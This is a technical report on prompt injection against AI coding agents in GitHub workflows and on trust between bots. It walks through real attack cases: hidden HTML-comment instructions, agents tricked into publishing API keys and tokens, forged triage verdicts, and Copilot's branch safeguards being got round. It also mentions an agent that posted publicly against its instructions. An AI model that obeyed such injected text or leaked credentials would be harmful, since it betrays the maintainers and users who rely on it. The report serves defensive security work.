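In *Claude Code Action Bug*, Sood compares the label flaw with two others that CodeAnt found, one in Claude Code on macOS and one in the simple-git software library. In each, the program made a correct check but later relied on something that could have changed since the check.

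CodeAnt prefers to fix this by identifying the authorised event by a permanent ID. GitHub gives every event in an issue's history its own ID and records who triggered it and when. If the action had the ID of the maintainer's label event, it could use that event's time regardless of what happened later. But Jha recommends this only where GitHub supplies the ID with the trigger, so it may not be possible for every kind of event.

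The action could instead require the label event in the history to have the same actor as the event it checked. This stopped the attack in CodeAnt's test, but Jha notes that a matching actor doesn't fully identify the event. If the maintainer applied the label again at 10:05, the original run could use that time and include the collaborator's comment from 10:02. This is less serious, because the maintainer could have read the comment before applying the label again. Matching the actor is much weaker if a bot applies labels for several people, because all those events have the same actor.

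Jha also suggests ignoring any label event that happened after GitHub delivered the original one. Together with matching the actor, this would exclude the maintainer's 10:05 event. The limit has to be the delivery time or something close to it, because if the action used the job's start time, label events that occurred while the job was queued could still move the cut-off.

If several events still match, Jha recommends that the action refuse to run. A triage collaborator might then be able to block the agent by creating extra label events. Maintainers could notice a blocked run and start another, whereas an altered commit might go unnoticed.

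### Saving the text or locking the issue

Even with the correct cut-off, a filter can only discard text that someone has edited since. A snapshot of the text stored at the time of the event would preserve the original words, so an attacker couldn't add a hostile instruction or remove a maintainer's warning by editing a comment.

The event data already includes part of this snapshot, namely the issue's title and description, and the new comment if a comment started the workflow. The action still has to fetch the earlier comments, so it needs to save them quickly and apply the cut-off to anything that changed before it saved them.

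When a user assigns an issue to Copilot cloud agent, GitHub's own coding agent, GitHub sends it the title, the description, the existing comments and any extra instructions from the user. Copilot doesn't see comments that people add to the issue afterwards, including legitimate corrections, so GitHub tells users to post those on the pull request that Copilot opens.

A snapshot does not protect against hostile text that was already there. If a stranger posted a comment a week before the maintainer started the agent, or someone with a stolen token altered a trusted user's issue the day before, the snapshot includes that text. The maintainer would have to notice it before starting the agent, which is difficult in a long discussion.

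A project can also prevent changes while the agent works. GitHub's *Implement lock-for-agent feature for issues* (2025) added an optional setting to GitHub Agentic Workflows, GitHub's system for running AI agents in Actions. When it is on, the workflow locks the issue before the agent starts and unlocks it when the agent finishes. This protects text that the agent reads while it works, which a filter that runs only at the start could miss. Someone could still change the text between the triggering event and the lock, because the workflow can't lock the issue until it is running.

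For a pull request, the agent's input also includes code. The pull request's author can push new code after a maintainer has asked for a review, and a cut-off for comments would not exclude it. To review only the version the maintainer asked about, the action would have to record the latest commit at the time of the request and download that commit.

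## Why a bot's comment should not count as a command

A project's own bots often comment on its issues, for example to summarize a bug report or post a test result. Some projects let an agent act on these comments much as it would on a maintainer's. This can look safe because GitHub reliably records which account posted each comment.

A bot's name shows which credential was used to post a comment, either an App's token or a service account's. This is evidence against simple impersonation, unless an attacker has stolen the credential, as happened with Trivy's aqua-bot. Even when the credential is safe, the name does not show who wrote the text the bot posted.

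### Bots that repeat what strangers write

Many bots pass on other people's words. A bot may copy a support request into an issue, quote the comment it is answering or summarise a long discussion. GitHub then lists the bot as the author of text that partly came from a stranger.

Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, describe a case from Kings_Herald, a small game bot for the chat service Discord. The bot files its users' feature requests as GitHub issues, and its owner has a coding agent implement them. In September 2026, a user requested a new game command that would also award them a million points, and asked the agent to keep the award secret during review. The user needed no role on the repository, only access to the game bot. Nakibly and Babo don't report whether the agent complied.

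The hidden part of the request was in an HTML comment, which GitHub doesn't display on its website but includes in the raw text that most agents receive. A bot that copies an issue's raw text into a comment also copies any hidden text and posts it under its own name.

### Agents that follow what they read

A bot without AI repeats text in ways its developer can predict, but prompt injection can also change what an AI bot writes or does.

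Aonan Guan, a security researcher, published an attack of this kind in April 2026 and named it "Comment and Control". ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces his account. Guan found the flaw in Anthropic's agent and then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong, whom SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* identifies as researchers at Johns Hopkins University. The attack worked on agents from three companies, and each agent published secrets on GitHub itself:

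- **Claude Code Security Review**, from Anthropic, posted an Anthropic key and a GitHub token on a pull request as though they were a security finding.
- **Gemini CLI Action**, from Google, posted its Gemini key publicly on an issue.
- **Copilot's coding agent**, from GitHub, put a file containing four credentials in a pull request.

Anyone who saw the "security finding" would have attributed it to the project's own review tool, although an outsider had determined its contents. An outsider who can make a review tool publish a secret can probably also make it label a dangerous change as safe or recommend a next step to another agent.

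These were demonstrations. An outsider could attack Claude Code Security Review this way only if the project's workflow gave pull requests from forks access to secrets, for instance by using `pull_request_target`.

All three companies paid Guan a bounty, but none of the responses he describes removes the underlying problem. Anthropic rated its flaw 9.4 out of 10, blocked one command and expanded its documentation. It said the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Guan objects that other commands can do the same thing, and recommends allowing only the tools an agent needs. GitHub had already given Copilot three extra protections, which filter secrets from the agent's commands, scan its commits and restrict its network access, but Guan got past all three. GitHub first closed his report as a known issue, then reopened it and called the exposure an architectural limitation.

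In June 2026, Microsoft reported an attempted attack that its researchers had observed in a public repository. The repository used an AI bot that responded to every new issue and could search the repository, read its files and open pull requests. A malicious issue disguised as a feature request led the bot to add an invisible image to a documentation page and propose the change. If someone had merged the change, the page would have run the attacker's code in visitors' browsers and stolen their login sessions.

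The repository was a fork of a well-known documentation project, and Microsoft believes the attacker was using it to test which attacks worked. The case is therefore better evidence of what such a bot will do than of harm to real users. It also shows how a stranger can get a bot to open a pull request, which a maintainer may examine less closely than one from an unknown account.

Nakibly and Babo's data give some idea of how often models comply with such attacks. They searched about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text aimed at AI agents and found 43 attacks. They then replayed these against five models, each using simulated tools and acting as the kind of agent the attacker had targeted. Four models never complied, and the fifth, OpenAI's small and fast gpt-5.6-luna, complied with eight of the attacks.

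That model followed four of the eight attacks that tried to forge an agent's verdict, such as a statement that an issue had passed triage, but only four of the 19 that tried to steal secrets. These samples are small, and each model faced each attack only once. But a forged verdict is what would mislead a second agent. Nakibly and Babo also note that small, fast models are the natural choice for bots that run on every new issue.

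### One name for every workflow

A repository's workflows share the name github-actions[bot]. An agent that obeys comments from that name will also obey comments from workflows added later by someone who doesn't know that an agent will treat them as commands.

The shared name also causes ordinary bugs. *thread-comments are not exclusive to github-actions bot* (2bndy5, 2024) fixed a code-checking tool that sometimes failed to recognise its own comments. The tool looked for comments from github-actions[bot], but some projects had supplied a personal access token, so its comments appeared under another name. After the fix, the tool looked for a hidden marker that it places at the start of each comment.

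A marker works well for finding an old comment to update. It is poor evidence of who wrote the comment, because anyone who can comment can type the same marker.

Some projects nevertheless use markers to coordinate agents. Nakibly and Babo found 1,519 hidden messages of this kind in 178 projects. In one project, each agent posts a claim to a task, waits eight seconds and rereads the discussion to see whether another agent claimed it first. A forged claim might only delay work. But 47 of the messages, in 10 projects, recorded an approval, a change's readiness to merge or a bypassed check, and forging one of those could do more damage. Nakibly and Babo did not examine whether the programs that read these messages check who wrote them, and they found no attack that copied a project's real marker.

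They recommend accepting a marker only from the project's own bots and trusted accounts. This may not be enough for github-actions[bot]. If any workflow repeats strangers' text, a stranger can include the marker in that text, and the resulting comment will have both the expected name and marker.

### A triage bot and a coding agent

Suppose a public project runs two agents. A triage bot reads every new issue, applies a label and posts a summary. It can write to issues but cannot change code. A coding agent can push code and starts when the triage bot posts that a bug is ready to fix. The project has added the triage bot to the coding agent's list of allowed bots, so the bot does not need write access to trigger it.

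A stranger opens an issue that describes a plausible bug and contains an instruction for the triage bot. The triage bot accepts issues from everyone, so it processes this one and repeats the instruction in its summary as the recommended fix. The coding agent's gate then lets the agent start because the triage bot is on its list of allowed accounts. Both gates have worked as the project configured them, but the stranger's instruction has reached an agent that can push code.

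The project could have predicted this by treating an output as no more trustworthy than its least trusted input. Suppose the project ranks trust at 0 for strangers, 1 for triage collaborators and 2 for people with write access. A maintainer wrote the triage bot's instructions (2) and a stranger wrote the issue (0), so the summary ranks at 0. The coding agent combines its own instructions (2), the project's code (2) and the summary (0), so its change also ranks at 0, and adding another bot to the chain never raises the rank.

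As Wang and colleagues point out, untrusted text that influences an agent does so under the workflow's authority. In the example, the stranger's effective authority therefore grows with each agent:

| Action | Stranger alone | Through the triage bot | Through both agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open an issue | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Apply a label | No | Yes | Yes |
| Post under the triage bot's name | No | Yes | Yes |
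| Push code | No | No | Yes |

The table shows the most a stranger could achieve. In practice the stranger has to mislead two models. Either might refuse, or the triage bot might leave the instruction out of its summary. But the coding agent may be more likely to act on a request in the summary than on the same request in the original issue, because its developer has told it to follow the triage bot.

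The rule is strict, since it gives the lowest rank to almost anything an agent writes about a stranger's issue. An agent's summary of the issue can still help a maintainer who reads it critically, but a person has to review it or a program has to restrict what it can contain before an agent with more authority acts on it.

The rule also helps a project apply the Agents Rule of Two, a test recommended by Microsoft under which an AI workflow should never combine untrusted input, access to sensitive systems or secrets, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. Each agent in the example seems to pass. The triage bot reads strangers' text and posts comments, but its tools may have no access to secrets. The coding agent has sensitive access and changes code, but appears to take its input from a trusted bot. Once the project ranks the summary as a stranger's text, it can see that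 the coding agent combines all three.

If the coding agent reads the whole discussion and has to work out for itself which comments came from the triage bot, it may also get this wrong. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that made Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI mistake part of a stranger's comment for a separate comment by a maintainer. GitHub had supplied the correct author, but the model misread where one comment ended and the next began. A stranger could presumably imitate a trusted bot in the same way.

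Choi and colleagues tested six models on JSON, a data format that GitHub's tools often use to return comments, and the attack succeeded between 31.3% and 43.3% of the time. Some of the best defences for agents reduced the success rate of ordinary prompt injection to between 0% and 0.7%, but this attack succeeded up to 50% of the time against them. A project that relies on knowing who wrote a comment should therefore check the author's name in ordinary code, before the text reaches the model. This check identifies the bot correctly, but the bot's comment may still contain a stranger's instruction.

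### GitHub's rule against loops

If the triage bot posts its summary with GITHUB_TOKEN, GitHub's loop rule keeps the comment from starting the coding agent. GitHub made the rule so that a workflow triggered by comments doesn't restart itself when it posts one, not as a security barrier between the two agents.

GitHub's *Triggering a workflow* lists a newer exception for pull requests, in addition to `workflow_dispatch` and `repository_dispatch`, the two events designed to start workflows on request. When a workflow uses `GITHUB_TOKEN` to open, update or reopen a pull request, GitHub prepares the usual workflows but holds them until someone with write access approves them.

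GitHub's *Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved* (2026) announced this change in June. Previously, a project's automated tests did not run on these pull requests, so people could accidentally merge them untested. GitHub requires approval to prevent generated code from automatically running workflows that may have access to sensitive information.

The loop rule covers only GITHUB_TOKEN, so GitHub suggests that developers who want one workflow to start another use an App's installation token or a personal access token. Pull requests created with either of these also skip the approval step. A developer whose coding agent fails to start can therefore fix the problem by giving the triage bot a different token, but this seemingly minor change connects every stranger's issue to an agent that can push code.

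Even a check for write access could fail if a workflow uses a maintainer's personal access token. One of GitHub's sample workflows runs when anyone opens an issue, and uses a personal access token to apply a label so that other workflows will run. GitHub attributes the label to the token's owner. If that owner is a maintainer and the label starts a coding agent, the agent's check for write access will pass even if a stranger opened the issue. GitHub wrote the sample to explain triggers, and it is harmless by itself because it starts no agent.

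The loop rule also doesn't limit what agents read. A comment posted with GITHUB_TOKEN stays in the discussion, so a coding agent that a maintainer starts the next day may read and follow it. The rule doesn't distinguish a hijacked agent from any other workflow either, because GitHub checks only which token caused the event.

### Why projects want bots to give commands

A bot's comment can prompt an agent to repair a failed test while no maintainer is awake. Bots can also keep routine work moving in projects whose maintainers have little time. If a person has to approve every step, the project loses much of the speed that agents were meant to provide.

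Demand for this kind of automation seems to be growing quickly. Nakibly and Babo found hidden messages between a project's own agents in new issues and pull requests from 11 projects in June 2026 and 69 in September. GitHub Agentic Workflows has a built-in list of trusted bots.

Under the least-trusted-input rule, an agent can reasonably follow some bot commands. For example, if a bot reports a failed test on the main branch and its report contains only the test's name, everything in the report came from people with write access, so an agent can act on it with little added risk. The bot is less trustworthy if it also tests pull requests from forks, because a stranger can then choose the name of a test or the wording of an error message.

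Attacks are rare, which is another reason a project might accept the risk. Nakibly and Babo found about one attack per 3.3 million items, counting only hidden text. That is less reassuring for prominent projects, since 19 of the 43 attacks targeted repositories belonging to six large technology companies. Nine included the names of the targeted agent's tools or output fields, which suggests the attackers had read the project's workflow files. In a public repository, an attacker could also read those files to learn which bot a coding agent obeys.

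### Safer ways to hand over work

A project can replace the triage bot's free text with fixed fields, such as an issue number and a category from a short list. An ordinary program then rejects anything else before the second workflow starts. A stranger may still influence which category the bot chooses, but cannot add an instruction.

Restricting a model's answer to a fixed format doesn't make the answer true. In one attack that Nakibly and Babo found, the attacker told a triage agent in a Microsoft project to report that an issue had passed its checks, and the agent only had to put the right values in two fields to do so. They advise against letting a model's verdict alone open a security gate. A field with fixed values is safe if the project could accept any of those values from a stranger. "Bug" and "question" would usually meet that standard, but "approved" would not.

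The project can send these fields explicitly by having the first workflow start a specific workflow with `workflow_dispatch`, so no agent has to watch for comments and interpret them. GitHub lets the developer limit an input to a list of choices or to true and false. It also allows free-text inputs, which could carry a stranger's instruction just as a comment does. GITHUB_TOKEN can send the dispatch, so the project doesn't need a longer-lived token, and the loop rule still applies to comments posted with that token.

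A separate job without an AI model should check the fields and send the dispatch, because a hijacked agent with permission to send one could choose when to send it and what values to include. Even then, a coding agent usually has to read the stranger's original issue directly to learn what to fix, so its change falls back to the lowest rank. The project can let the agent prepare a change, but a person should review it before it takes effect.

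Human approval works only if the person sees what the agent will read. In Guan's attack on Copilot, someone assigned the agent an issue that looked harmless because GitHub did not display the hidden instructions. A person who approves a triage bot's summary may likewise miss something suspicious that the bot left out. In Choi and colleagues' tests, the agents asked for confirmation before running a command, but described the command as a maintainer's suggestion. The person should check the original issue and the proposed change, and not rely on the agent's explanation, which may be wrong.

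Removing hidden text makes this easier. None of the models in Nakibly and Babo's replay followed an attack after the researchers removed the HTML comments. Removing all hidden text would also delete messages that projects write for their own agents, so Nakibly and Babo suggest removing only what outsiders write and keeping what the project's members and bots write. A bot that copies outsiders' issues would undermine this filter, because the copied text would appear to come from the project. The project should make that bot remove hidden text before it posts.

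The final approval before a merge should also come from a person. GitHub (2022) introduced a setting that controls whether GitHub Actions can approve pull requests, because a user could otherwise use a workflow to give the approval that should come from a second person. To avoid breaking existing workflows, GitHub initially let these automated approvals count by default, although an organisation's admin could turn them off. A project that relies on human review of its agents' changes should check this setting, because otherwise one bot may be able to approve another's changes.

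## Trivy's aqua-bot: a trusted account under an attacker's control

Trivy is an open-source program that scans software for known vulnerabilities. Its developer, Aqua Security, used a service account called aqua-bot to publish releases and do other routine work across its repositories. In March 2026, an attacker used aqua-bot to distribute malicious software. They held a credential that let them act as aqua-bot, so they didn't have to imitate or mislead it.

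An AI agent that accepted requests from aqua-bot could not have detected the compromise by checking the account's identity. A comment posted with the stolen credential would come from the right account, with the right numeric ID and write access. It would also pass Claude Code Action's "human actor" check. Aqua reports no such comment, and the attacker had little need for one, because aqua-bot's access was enough for the attack.

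### The theft in February

Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) traces the attack to late February, when attackers exploited a misconfigured workflow and extracted a privileged token. The workflow ran on `pull_request_target`, which gave it access to secrets, and it ran code from the pull request. It had been in the repository since October 2025, and BoostSecurity's scanner, poutine, flagged it that November.

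Robert (2026), in *Trivy wiped out after a supply chain attack by an AI bot*, relays a timeline that Trivy's lead maintainer compiled from GitHub's audit logs. All times are in UTC:

- **27 February, 00:18:** Someone opens a pull request that starts the faulty workflow, then closes it almost immediately.
- **27 February, 12:01:** Unauthorised use of the token begins.
- **28 February, 03:17:** An account called hackerbot-claw opens and closes its own pull request.
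- **1 March, 00:14:** A script begins deleting Trivy's releases.
- **1 March, 00:27:** The attacker renames the repository and puts an empty one in its place.

The token belonged to aqua-bot. *20 Days Later* (Proulx, 2026) reports that at least 33 workflows in Aqua's organisation used it. Aqua has not published the token's exact permissions, but Proulx infers from the name of the stored secret, ORG_REPO_TOKEN, that it covered repositories across the organisation.

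The attacker also published two malicious versions of Trivy's extension for the VS Code editor. These ran up to five AI agents, including Claude and Codex, on a developer's computer and told them to collect passwords and keys. The instructions came from software the developer had installed, so a check on GitHub identities would not have applied.

### hackerbot-claw

The hackerbot-claw account described itself as an "autonomous security research agent powered by claude-opus-4-5" and asked for cryptocurrency donations. StepSecurity (2026), a company that monitors GitHub workflows, dates the account's campaign from 21 February to 2 March. The account looked for public repositories with insecure workflows and tried a different technique on each. InfoQ (2026) reports that hackerbot-claw ran code in five of seven repositories, while Robert counts at least four confirmed cases.

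One of hackerbot-claw's attacks targeted an AI reviewer. In the repository ambient-code/platform, it replaced the CLAUDE.md file with instructions to change another file and post a false approval. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused and posted a warning.

The account's description of itself doesn't rule out a person directing it. Robert states that an autonomous bot, not a human, carried out the attack, but the speed and variety of the attempts would also fit a person using an AI agent as a tool.

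It's also unclear whether hackerbot-claw stole the token. Sharma (2026), in *Trivy Compromised a Second Time*, writes that hackerbot-claw stole it on 28 February, but the audit log shows someone using the token about 15 hours before hackerbot-claw's pull request to Trivy. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* (2026) attributes the earlier pull request to the account MegaGame10418 and estimates that the attacker had the token by 00:27 on 27 February.

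The maintainer believes one attacker probably controlled both accounts, and the logs support this. On 28 February, aqua-bot created branches with the same unusual emoji name that hackerbot-claw used in its own pull requests, so whoever ran hackerbot-claw probably had aqua-bot's token, even if they used another account to steal it.

### Why replacing the credentials did not end the attack

Aqua disclosed the incident on 1 March and rotated its credentials. It later found that the rotation "was not fully comprehensive" and that the attacker had kept access through credentials that still worked.

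A project that replaces its credentials in the wrong order can expose the new ones. Suppose a thief holds a GitHub token, and the project replaces its software registry password first. While the token still works, the thief may be able to use it to run a workflow that reads the new password. If the project then revokes the token the next day, the thief still has that password.

GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database, says Aqua's rotation took a few days and that the attacker could have stolen new secrets during that time. Enterprise Security Tech quotes Itay Shakury, Aqua's vice president of open source, as saying that "attackers may have been privy to refreshed tokens". Both describe a possibility that Aqua did not confirm.

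BoostSecurity initially reported that Aqua had never replaced the February token, then withdrew the claim. Adnan Khan, the researcher who found Cline's flaw, had noticed that six consecutive scheduled runs of a workflow that used the token failed, starting on 28 February. The workflow began succeeding again on the evening of 1 March, which suggests that the old token had stopped working and Aqua had installed a new one.

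If that interpretation is right, the attacker already had another credential by 1 March, because the script deleted Trivy's releases while those runs were still failing. hackerbot-claw also claimed to have revoked the stolen token, which would explain the failures, but the only evidence for this is the attacker's own statement.

The attacker therefore probably did not use the February token in March. Given Aqua's account and the GCVE advisory, the attacker likely either kept a different credential that Aqua had missed or stole a replacement during the rotation. Proulx leaves open how the attacker regained access, and Aqua's later updates do not identify the credential.

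Aqua could have avoided the second possibility by revoking every exposed credential before issuing new ones. This would have interrupted its automation, but an attacker without a working token could not have collected the replacements. Snyk's *Trivy GitHub Actions Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) also recommends testing that old credentials no longer work, a check Cline adopted after it deleted the wrong token.

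### The poisoned release and rewritten tags

At about 17:43 UTC on 19 March, the attacker published a tag for a new version of Trivy, 0.69.4. The tag triggered Aqua's own release workflow, which built the malicious program and distributed it through GitHub and three package registries.

The label pointed to a forged commit that carried the name of DmitriyLewen, a Trivy maintainer. That commit made the workflow use a second forged commit, which carried the name of Guillermo Rauch, the head of the software company Vercel. The attacker could copy these names without stealing anything, but needed a working credential to publish the release.

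The attacker also changed trivy-action, which other projects use to run Trivy in their workflows. Most of these projects refer to a version by its tag, a label that someone with write access can move to different code. The new code stole passwords and keys before it ran the normal scan, so the results looked ordinary. According to Proulx, more than 10,000 workflows refer to trivy-action.

According to Aqua's timeline, the attacker moved 76 of trivy-action's 77 tags, and OSV's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain briefly compromised* (2026) gives the same figures. Proulx and Snyk say 75 of 76, and Aqua's page also gives 75 in a passage based on research by the security company Socket. All of these accounts agree that one tag, 0.35.0, was not moved.

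Aqua and Snyk differ on why the tag escaped. Aqua credits GitHub's immutable releases, a feature meant to prevent changes after publication, but also says on the same page that the tag already pointed to the code the attacker was using as a base. Snyk gives only the second reason. If that reason is correct, the attacker never tried to move the tag, so its survival is weak evidence of how well the feature works.

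Aqua says it identified and contained the attack at about 20:38. But *Trivy Supply Chain Compromise* (ramimac, 2026) records aqua-bot adding malicious workflows to three more repositories between 21:31 and 21:36. By Aqua's own figures, trivy-action remained unsafe until 05:40 the next morning.

The stolen credentials then led to attacks on other projects. OpenSourceMalware (2026) reports that LiteLLM, a library for connecting software to language models, had its publishing token stolen because its workflow ran the compromised Trivy.

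### The second service account

On 22 March, the attacker published malicious Trivy images again and made internal Aqua repositories public. The Hacker News (2026) attributes the repository changes to another service account, Argon-DevOps-Mgt, which had access to both Aqua's open-source and internal organisations. Aqua does not name this account in its updates.

It is fairly clear that the attacker stole aqua-bot's token before the Argon token. The first theft was in February, and Paul McCarty, the researcher quoted by The Hacker News, thinks the second probably happened during the later compromise of Trivy's workflows.

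It's less clear how the attacker regained control of aqua-bot in March. ramimac asks whether the attacker got in through aqua-bot on 19 March or stole its new token only after the malicious release had started running. A commit dated 16 March under aqua-bot's name is at most weak evidence of earlier access, because the attacker forged names and dates on other commits.

### Why aqua-bot's reach mattered more than its name

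Using aqua-bot gave the attacker some cover because maintainers were used to seeing it publish releases and propose version updates. But projects that used trivy-action did not check who had moved its tags, so they would have received the same malicious code if the attacker had used an obscure account with the same access.

Proulx inferred that access from what aqua-bot did. In the Trivy repository, it could publish releases, delete tags and remove a discussion. It could also publish releases of setup-trivy, an action that installs Trivy, and open pull requests on trivy-action. A token that could write only to Trivy would still have allowed a malicious Trivy release, but it could not have changed the two actions.

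Using one powerful token in at least 33 workflows also made it easier to steal, because a mistake in any of them could expose it. The faulty workflow's name, API Diff Check, suggests that it compared versions of Trivy's programming interface, a job with no obvious need for access to the whole organisation.

The same applies to a project that gives its AI agent a service account. If the agent only labels issues in one repository but its token can publish software from 20, anyone who steals the token can publish from all 20, regardless of the agent's instructions or permitted tools.

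### What a thief gets from each kind of token

Aqua could have used a GitHub App for this work and given each job an installation token limited to one repository. The table compares the two arrangements, assuming the App's token can write code in the Trivy repository.

| | Long-lived token for the organisation | App token for the Trivy repository |
|---|---|---|
| What can the thief change? | Any repository the service account can change | Only Trivy |
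| How long does the token work? | Until it expires or someone revokes it, which may take months | At most one hour |
| Could the thief publish a malicious Trivy release? | Yes | Yes, within the hour |
| Could the thief move trivy-action's tags? | Yes | No |

An installation token's shorter lifetime alone could have made a large difference in February. If BoostSecurity's estimate is right, the attacker received the token more than 11 hours before the first unauthorised use in the audit log, by which time an installation token would have expired.

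An attacker who expected a short-lived token could have prepared a script to use it at once. On 22 March, the attacker changed all 44 of Aqua's internal repositories in less than two minutes, so even a token that expires after an hour can last long enough for serious damage. BoostSecurity's *AquaSecurity's Trivy Supply Chain Compromise Incident Response Guide* (2026) acknowledges that attackers can also steal short-lived credentials, but argues that the narrow window significantly limits the harm. Restricting the token to one repository limits the damage even when the attacker acts quickly.

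These limits fail if the thief also gets the App's signing key, so the project should keep that key out of jobs that run code from outsiders. It also has to fix the faulty workflow, or the thief can steal another token.

### What would have revealed the misuse

Checking aqua-bot's name or role could not have revealed the theft, but its behaviour was unusual. On 19 March, it deleted a tag for version 0.70.0 eight minutes after the malicious release began. Later it published seven releases of setup-trivy in under three minutes, although no workflow had run in that repository. BoostSecurity's monitoring flagged the deletion and the rapid releases as they happened.

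GitHub's audit log recorded the country and software behind each request, along with a fingerprint of the token. Trivy's maintainers used these details to link the February accounts. An alert for requests from an unfamiliar country or program might have drawn attention to the stolen token sooner, although a careful attacker could imitate the usual pattern.

The malicious commits contained signs of forgery too. Those behind the trivy-action tags lacked the signatures that the original commits had, and some were dated 2021 or 2022 although they followed a commit from March 2026. Proulx argues that requiring signed commits on protected branches and release tags would have blocked the attack. This would help only if the attacker could not obtain a valid signature or turn off the requirement, so aqua-bot should not have had admin access.

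The attacker's most damaging change was to force existing trivy-action tags to point to different commits. Moving a tag this way does not create an event in GitHub Archive, a public record of activity on the site, so a monitor that relied on the archive would have missed it. A project could instead record which commit each tag points to and raise an alert if a tag moves.

Projects that used trivy-action could detect the theft themselves. StepSecurity's monitoring tool detected workflows contacting an internet address they had never used before. One of these workflows belonged to k8gb, which pinned trivy-action to an exact commit. Pinning normally protects against moved tags, but the update bot Renovate had opened a pull request replacing that commit with the malicious one, and the workflow ran on the pull request.

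The attacker also tried to slow the response. They used aqua-bot to delete the discussion where people were sharing information about the attack, and dozens of other accounts flooded the replacement discussion with meaningless praise. A project therefore needs a place to post warnings where its own bots cannot delete them.

Aqua has since reset all of its credentials and tightened access. In *Trivy Security incident 2026-03-19 conclusion* (itaysk, 2026), the project apologised for failing to protect Trivy's supply chain adequately.

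### Misuse without a thief

An account can also act against its owner's wishes even if its credential has not been stolen. In a July 2026 post on long-horizon models, which work on tasks for long periods, OpenAI described an agent that posted to public GitHub against its instructions, with no outside attacker involved. Replacing credentials does not address this kind of failure, but restricting where an agent can write can limit the damage from both its own mistakes and a stolen credential.

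## GitHub's limits on Copilot's cloud agent and on who may run workflows

A limit on what an agent can do is more dependable if GitHub enforces it than if every project has to build its own. Most of the gates described so far rely on a developer writing the right condition in a workflow file, or on an action's maker checking the right account. GitHub has built stricter rules into Copilot cloud agent, its own coding agent. GitHub also lets administrators decide which accounts and events may start workflows, regardless of the conditions in the workflow files.

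### Who can start Copilot and what it reads

According to GitHub's *Application card*, Copilot cloud agent takes a task from an issue, a pull request comment or a chat, writes code on a branch and opens a pull request. The agent works in an environment that GitHub destroys after the session, and a firewall restricts which outside addresses it can contact.

Only users with write access can start Copilot's cloud agent, and GitHub never shows it comments from anyone else. By default, Claude Code Action also requires write access to start it but doesn't hide comments from users without that access, so Claude may read a triage collaborator's comment once a maintainer has started it. In CodeAnt's example, Copilot would never have received the collaborator's value, whatever the timing of the label events.

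The second rule covers comments, but a stranger can also write the issue itself. When a maintainer assigns that issue to Copilot, the agent receives the stranger's title and description. GitHub relies on the maintainer to read them first, and it removes hidden text such as HTML comments so the agent doesn't receive instructions the maintainer can't see. This hasn't always worked, since Guan's attack on Copilot used instructions that GitHub did not display.

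Copilot can also receive tasks and context from outside applications such as Slack, Microsoft Teams and Jira. GitHub's rule about comments refers to repository roles, which many people in a company's Slack channel or Jira project don't have. A project that connects these applications should find out whose messages the agent will read.

### What a hijacked Copilot could do

GitHub's other restrictions apply after the agent has started, so they still help if hostile text gets through.

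| Restriction | What it prevents if someone hijacks the agent |
|---|---|
| The agent can push to only one branch | Changing the main branch or moving a release tag |
| It cannot mark its pull request as ready, approve it or merge it | Putting its own change into the project |
| Workflows on its changes wait for a person with write access to approve them | Running a workflow that the agent has written or altered |
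| The person who requested the pull request cannot approve it | Using the agent to avoid review by a second person |

GitHub usually creates a new branch for the task, but if someone mentions Copilot on an existing pull request, the agent can push to that pull request's branch instead. The agent can't run Git commands directly, and it is subject to the same branch protections and required checks as other contributors.

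The approval step for workflows matters because Copilot can edit workflow files and works in the project's own repository, where workflows can use secrets. Without that step, a hijacked agent could write a workflow that copies the project's secrets and start it by pushing the file.

These restrictions protect the project's code better than they protect any secrets the agent can read. Guan got Copilot to place four credentials in a pull request, where an outsider could see them before anyone approved or merged anything. A hijacked agent can also propose a harmful change that looks ordinary. GitHub scans the agent's code for leaked secrets, dangerous new dependencies and known kinds of security flaw, but a reviewer still has to notice a change that does something the maintainers never wanted.

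### Why the person who asks cannot approve

Many projects require at least one approval before a merge, and GitHub doesn't count approval from the person who opened the pull request, so at least two people agree to every change.

Copilot could have weakened this rule. If a developer called Alice asks Copilot for a change, Copilot writes it, so Alice is technically not its author. She could otherwise approve the pull request and merge a change that nobody else had examined, as could a thief who controlled her account. GitHub prevents this by treating Alice's request much like a pull request of her own, so someone else has to approve the change.

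This rule preserves two-person review only where a project already requires it. A project that requires no approvals may let Alice merge the change alone. The rule compares accounts, so it doesn't detect when one person controls two of them. If Alice has the token for a service account with write access, she could request the change from her own account and approve it from the service account.

The user who asks Copilot to create a pull request loses the right to approve it. GitHub's documentation doesn't say that the same rule applies to someone else who later asks Copilot to change the pull request. Reviewers can check who requested each change because GitHub records this in the commits.

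### How GitHub attributes Copilot's commits

Copilot appears as the author of its commits, and the developer who assigned the issue or requested the change appears as co-author. GitHub signs each commit and includes a link to the log of the session that produced it.

The signature makes this record much more reliable than an ordinary commit's author name, which anyone can fake. A reviewer can confirm that Copilot made the commit, see who asked for it and read what the agent did. Administrators can also find the agent's actions in the audit log.

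The commit doesn't name everyone who influenced it. If a maintainer assigns Copilot an issue that a stranger wrote, the commit lists the maintainer as co-author and doesn't mention the stranger. An investigator would have to read the issue and the session log to find out whose words the agent followed.

### Khan's test of the agent

GitHub released the agent as a public preview on 19 May 2025. Two days later, Adnan Khan reported a way for an outsider to use the agent to steal a repository's secrets. Khan, who later found Cline's flaw, describes the test in *Copilot or Coconspirator*.

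For the attack to work, a maintainer had to assign Copilot a reasonable-looking issue that the outsider had written. The outsider could change the issue after the maintainer assigned it but before Copilot read it, then restore the original text, so the maintainer had no opportunity to see the hostile version. In Khan's test, Copilot followed the altered text and added an insecure workflow to its branch.

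GitHub required approval only for runs that Copilot triggered, though it had assumed that this new workflow could not run without approval. An outsider could trigger it from another account, without any further action by the maintainer, and get the repository's secrets and a token with full write access.

Within two days of the report, GitHub stopped outsiders from starting workflows on Copilot's branches in this way. It fixed the timing flaw in July 2025 and paid Khan a bounty at the end of that month. François Proulx of BoostSecurity independently found the same vulnerability a few days after Khan.

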